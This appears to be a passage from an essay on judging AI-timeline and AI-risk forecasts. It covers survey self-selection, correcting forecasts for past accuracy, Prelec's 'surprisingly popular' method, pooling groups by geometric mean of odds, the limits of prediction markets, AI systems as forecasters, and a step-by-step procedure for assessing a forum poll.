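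AI Impacts came close to running the necessary experiment in 2023. It offered $50 to a pilot group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone. The early answers could reveal whether payment brought in people with different views only if the difference was large. With 150 answers in one group and 80 in the other, for example, if about 38% of respondents gave a particular answer, the groups would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

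### Correcting for past accuracy

If a community's earlier forecasts have resolved, one can correct its new forecasts for the direction and size of its past errors. Suppose it gave each of 20 AI milestones a 40% chance and 12 of them happened. The forecast odds were 0.67 and the observed odds were 1.5, so the community's odds were too low by a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the odds of a new 20% forecast by 2.25 raises it to 36%. One can also give more weight to individuals or groups with better records.

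This corrects for every cause of error, including selection, without anyone having to identify them. But it assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones and that the forecasters haven't changed. Twelve successes out of 20 may also reflect a single year of fast progress.

Another problem is that forecasters may learn from their mistakes. Todd explains that his early forecasts were too low partly because he put them about halfway between the older, slower trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. He also didn't appreciate that, on the trend he was following, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Raising his later forecasts to make up for his earlier errors would correct the same errors twice.

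A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but wrongly predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo picked these examples to make a point, but they are a good reason not to trust forecasters on laws or elections just because they were right about benchmarks.

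Correcting distant forecasts is riskier still. Todd's rule that events take one to three times as long as company leaders say is based on predictions about the next year or two. It would turn a forecast of AGI in 14 years into a range of 14 to 42 years. The correction for the 20 milestones would raise a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 to about 11%, although the milestones provide no evidence about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so neither adjustment has much basis.

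### Asking people to predict one another's answers

A majority can be wrong because most people lack some piece of evidence. In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed asking everyone what they think is true and what share of others will agree. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they called "surprisingly popular".

Suppose 40% of a group say AI will pass some milestone by 2030, but on average they predict that only 25% will say so. "Yes" is surprisingly popular, so the method chooses it even though most people said no. The reasoning is that people who know something unusual realise that others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People without the information have no reason to expect many yes answers, so both groups underestimate the share who say yes.

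The peer predictions in *Futures with Digital Minds* come from a similar pair of questions, about the probability that computers with subjective experience would exist by 2040.

| Group | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 33.2% | 35% |
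| Forecasters (7 people) | 30.4% | 15% |

The same logic gives contradictory results for these probabilities. The first group's answers were higher than its members expected, which suggests that the true probability is higher than the group's typical answer. The forecasters' answers were lower than expected, which suggests the opposite, although seven people are too few for much confidence.

A more basic problem is that the method could treat the effect of self-selection as hidden knowledge. This would happen if the AI experts who chose to answer the survey were unusually confident that such computers would arrive soon. The experts may then have been right about their field as a whole, with a median of 32%. One participant expected self-selection to raise the digital minds researchers' answers, and another thought sceptical social scientists would be less likely to take part.

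Organisers could reduce this problem by asking people to predict how a named population would answer and then surveying a random sample of it. They would still need a high response rate. And on questions about the distant future, nobody can yet check whether the surprisingly popular answer is right.

### Pooling by group

When two groups disagree, an average of all the individuals depends on how many people from each group took part. Counting each group once avoids this. The usual way to combine small probabilities is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which for two groups is

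pooled odds = √(odds of group 1 × odds of group 2)

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. These are odds of 0.0309 and 0.0038. Their geometric mean, which weights the two groups equally, is 0.0109, or a probability of about 1.1%. If each person had given their group's answer and counted equally, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts would have produced a pooled forecast of 0.8%. With 39 superforecasters and 72 experts, the same answers would have produced 1.5%.

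But the result depends on how someone chooses to group the forecasters. Splitting the experts into academics and company staff, both at 3%, would give them twice the superforecasters' weight and raise the result to 1.5%. The geometric mean also fails if any group answers 0%, because the result is then 0% whatever the other groups answer.

The ordinary average of the two estimates is 1.7%. It suits a reader who thinks one of the groups has the right probability and gives each an even chance of being that group. Neither average adds information to the groups' estimates, so the 1.1% is a compromise and not evidence that the risk is 1.1%. If the two estimates are both too high or both too low, the compromise will be too.

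### Prediction markets

A prediction market pays outsiders to correct a community's mistakes. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. If enthusiasts push the price too high, even a few sceptics with enough money can profit by betting against them.

Prediction markets work poorly for distant events because traders must lock up their money. Suppose a trader believes an event has a 70% chance, could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and gets no interest on money in the market. A contract that pays $1 in 20 years if the event happens is worth only 0.70 ÷ 1.05²⁰, or 26 cents, to this trader. A contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen is worth 11 cents, so the trader won't bet against the event unless the contract for it costs more than 89 cents.

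| Years until payment | Trader bets on the event if the price is below | Trader bets against it if the price is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67 cents | 71 cents |
| 5 | 55 cents | 76 cents |
| 20 | 26 cents | 89 cents |

Between the two prices, a trader gains nothing by correcting the market. A group of enthusiasts could therefore keep a 20-year contract at 85 cents even if every outsider thought the event had a 70% chance. Paying interest on the locked money would largely solve this. However, people who bet on human extinction could never collect if they were right, and a bet on AGI might pay out when money matters much less.

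Short-dated markets can be wrong too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes him. If the story is true, the prices must have contained large errors, but founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example from a much larger market. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted towards betting that American interest rates wouldn't rise further. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose the example itself, but the example still shows traders overreacting together to the same news.

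Traders also choose which markets to enter. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that markets cover only a small range of questions of general interest, and that people exploit the wording of the rules. A market price is therefore most useful as a check on an AI forecast when the question resolves soon, has clear rules and attracts traders from outside the AI community.

### AI systems as forecasters

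An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, combined with a program that guides it through a long research process. It can answer every question on a list, which removes some kinds of selection, such as forecasters skipping dull questions or declining to take part. But selection still affects the text it learns from, because people chose to write that text and developers chose to include it.

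AI forecasters are now close in accuracy to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability, takes some of its questions from databases, on matters such as share prices, and others from prediction sites.

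The superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better by working in teams and revising often.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares professional forecasters and AI bots more directly, using Metaculus data. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so including the weaker bots lowered the team's score considerably.

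de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why he no longer thinks that AI can't compete with skilled people. He works with an AI forecasting company, whose system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, he writes, an AI can do research that would take him a week. But he finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and misapply probability.

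An AI forecast may also repeat other people's opinions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions from prediction sites. According to Good Judgment, the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August had clearly beaten those prices. So if an AI has seen the Metaculus date for AGI and gives a similar one, its forecast adds little independent evidence.

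Hiding the price wouldn't remove the influence of the training text. People who think AI is important write much more about its future than people who don't, so the training text may contain many more arguments for short timelines than against them. The language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gave an estimate at the upper end of the 5% to 10% range of medians from published researchers. The models may have reproduced the views of people who worry about AI, or reached a similar conclusion from the same arguments.

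Language models also wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. If later models are trained on such texts, some of their apparent agreement with the literature will be agreement with earlier models.

However, AI forecasters haven't simply repeated the enthusiasts' optimism. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI forecasters seem to have made the same mistake as human superforecasters, possibly because both rely heavily on how often similar things happened in the past. In a test from about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This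 is a problem because many long-run forecasts about AI depend on AGI arriving first.

Researchers could test for inherited views by training otherwise identical models with and without text from AI safety forums and comparing their forecasts. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Many AI forecasters use the same few underlying models, so agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than one forecast.

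### A procedure for a new forecast

Suppose 300 of an online forum's 2,000 members answer a poll, and 60% of them expect AGI by 2035. A reader could assess the result in this order:

1. Write down the exact event, the date and the wording of the question. Compare the poll only with forecasts that define AGI in a similar way and ask for the same kind of answer.
2. Find out who could have answered and how many did. Here 15% answered, so the true share of members who expect AGI by 2035 is between 9% and 94%. The poll provides no information about people outside the forum.
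3. Compare respondents with all members on any recorded traits, such as profession or how often they post. Reweight the answers if the groups differ, and look for randomised payments or reminders that would allow a test for hidden selection.
4. Calculate how much selection would overturn the claim. The observed odds are 1.5, so "most members expect AGI by 2035" is false if people who expect it were more than 1.5 times as likely to answer. Selection that strong is quite possible on a forum, so the claim is fragile.
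5. Look up the same people's earlier forecasts, including those on events that haven't happened. Use any consistent error to correct forecasts on similar subjects over similar periods. For a date as far off as 2035, treat a good or bad record only as a reason for more or less trust.
6. Find a group that people joined for different reasons, such as superforecasters or economists. If the two disagree, report both forecasts. Pool them only if a decision requires a single number, and say how the groups were defined.
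7. Check markets and AI forecasters on events due in the next year or two, and find out whether they had already seen the community's forecast.
8. Plan for a range of dates and decide in advance what would change it. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research.
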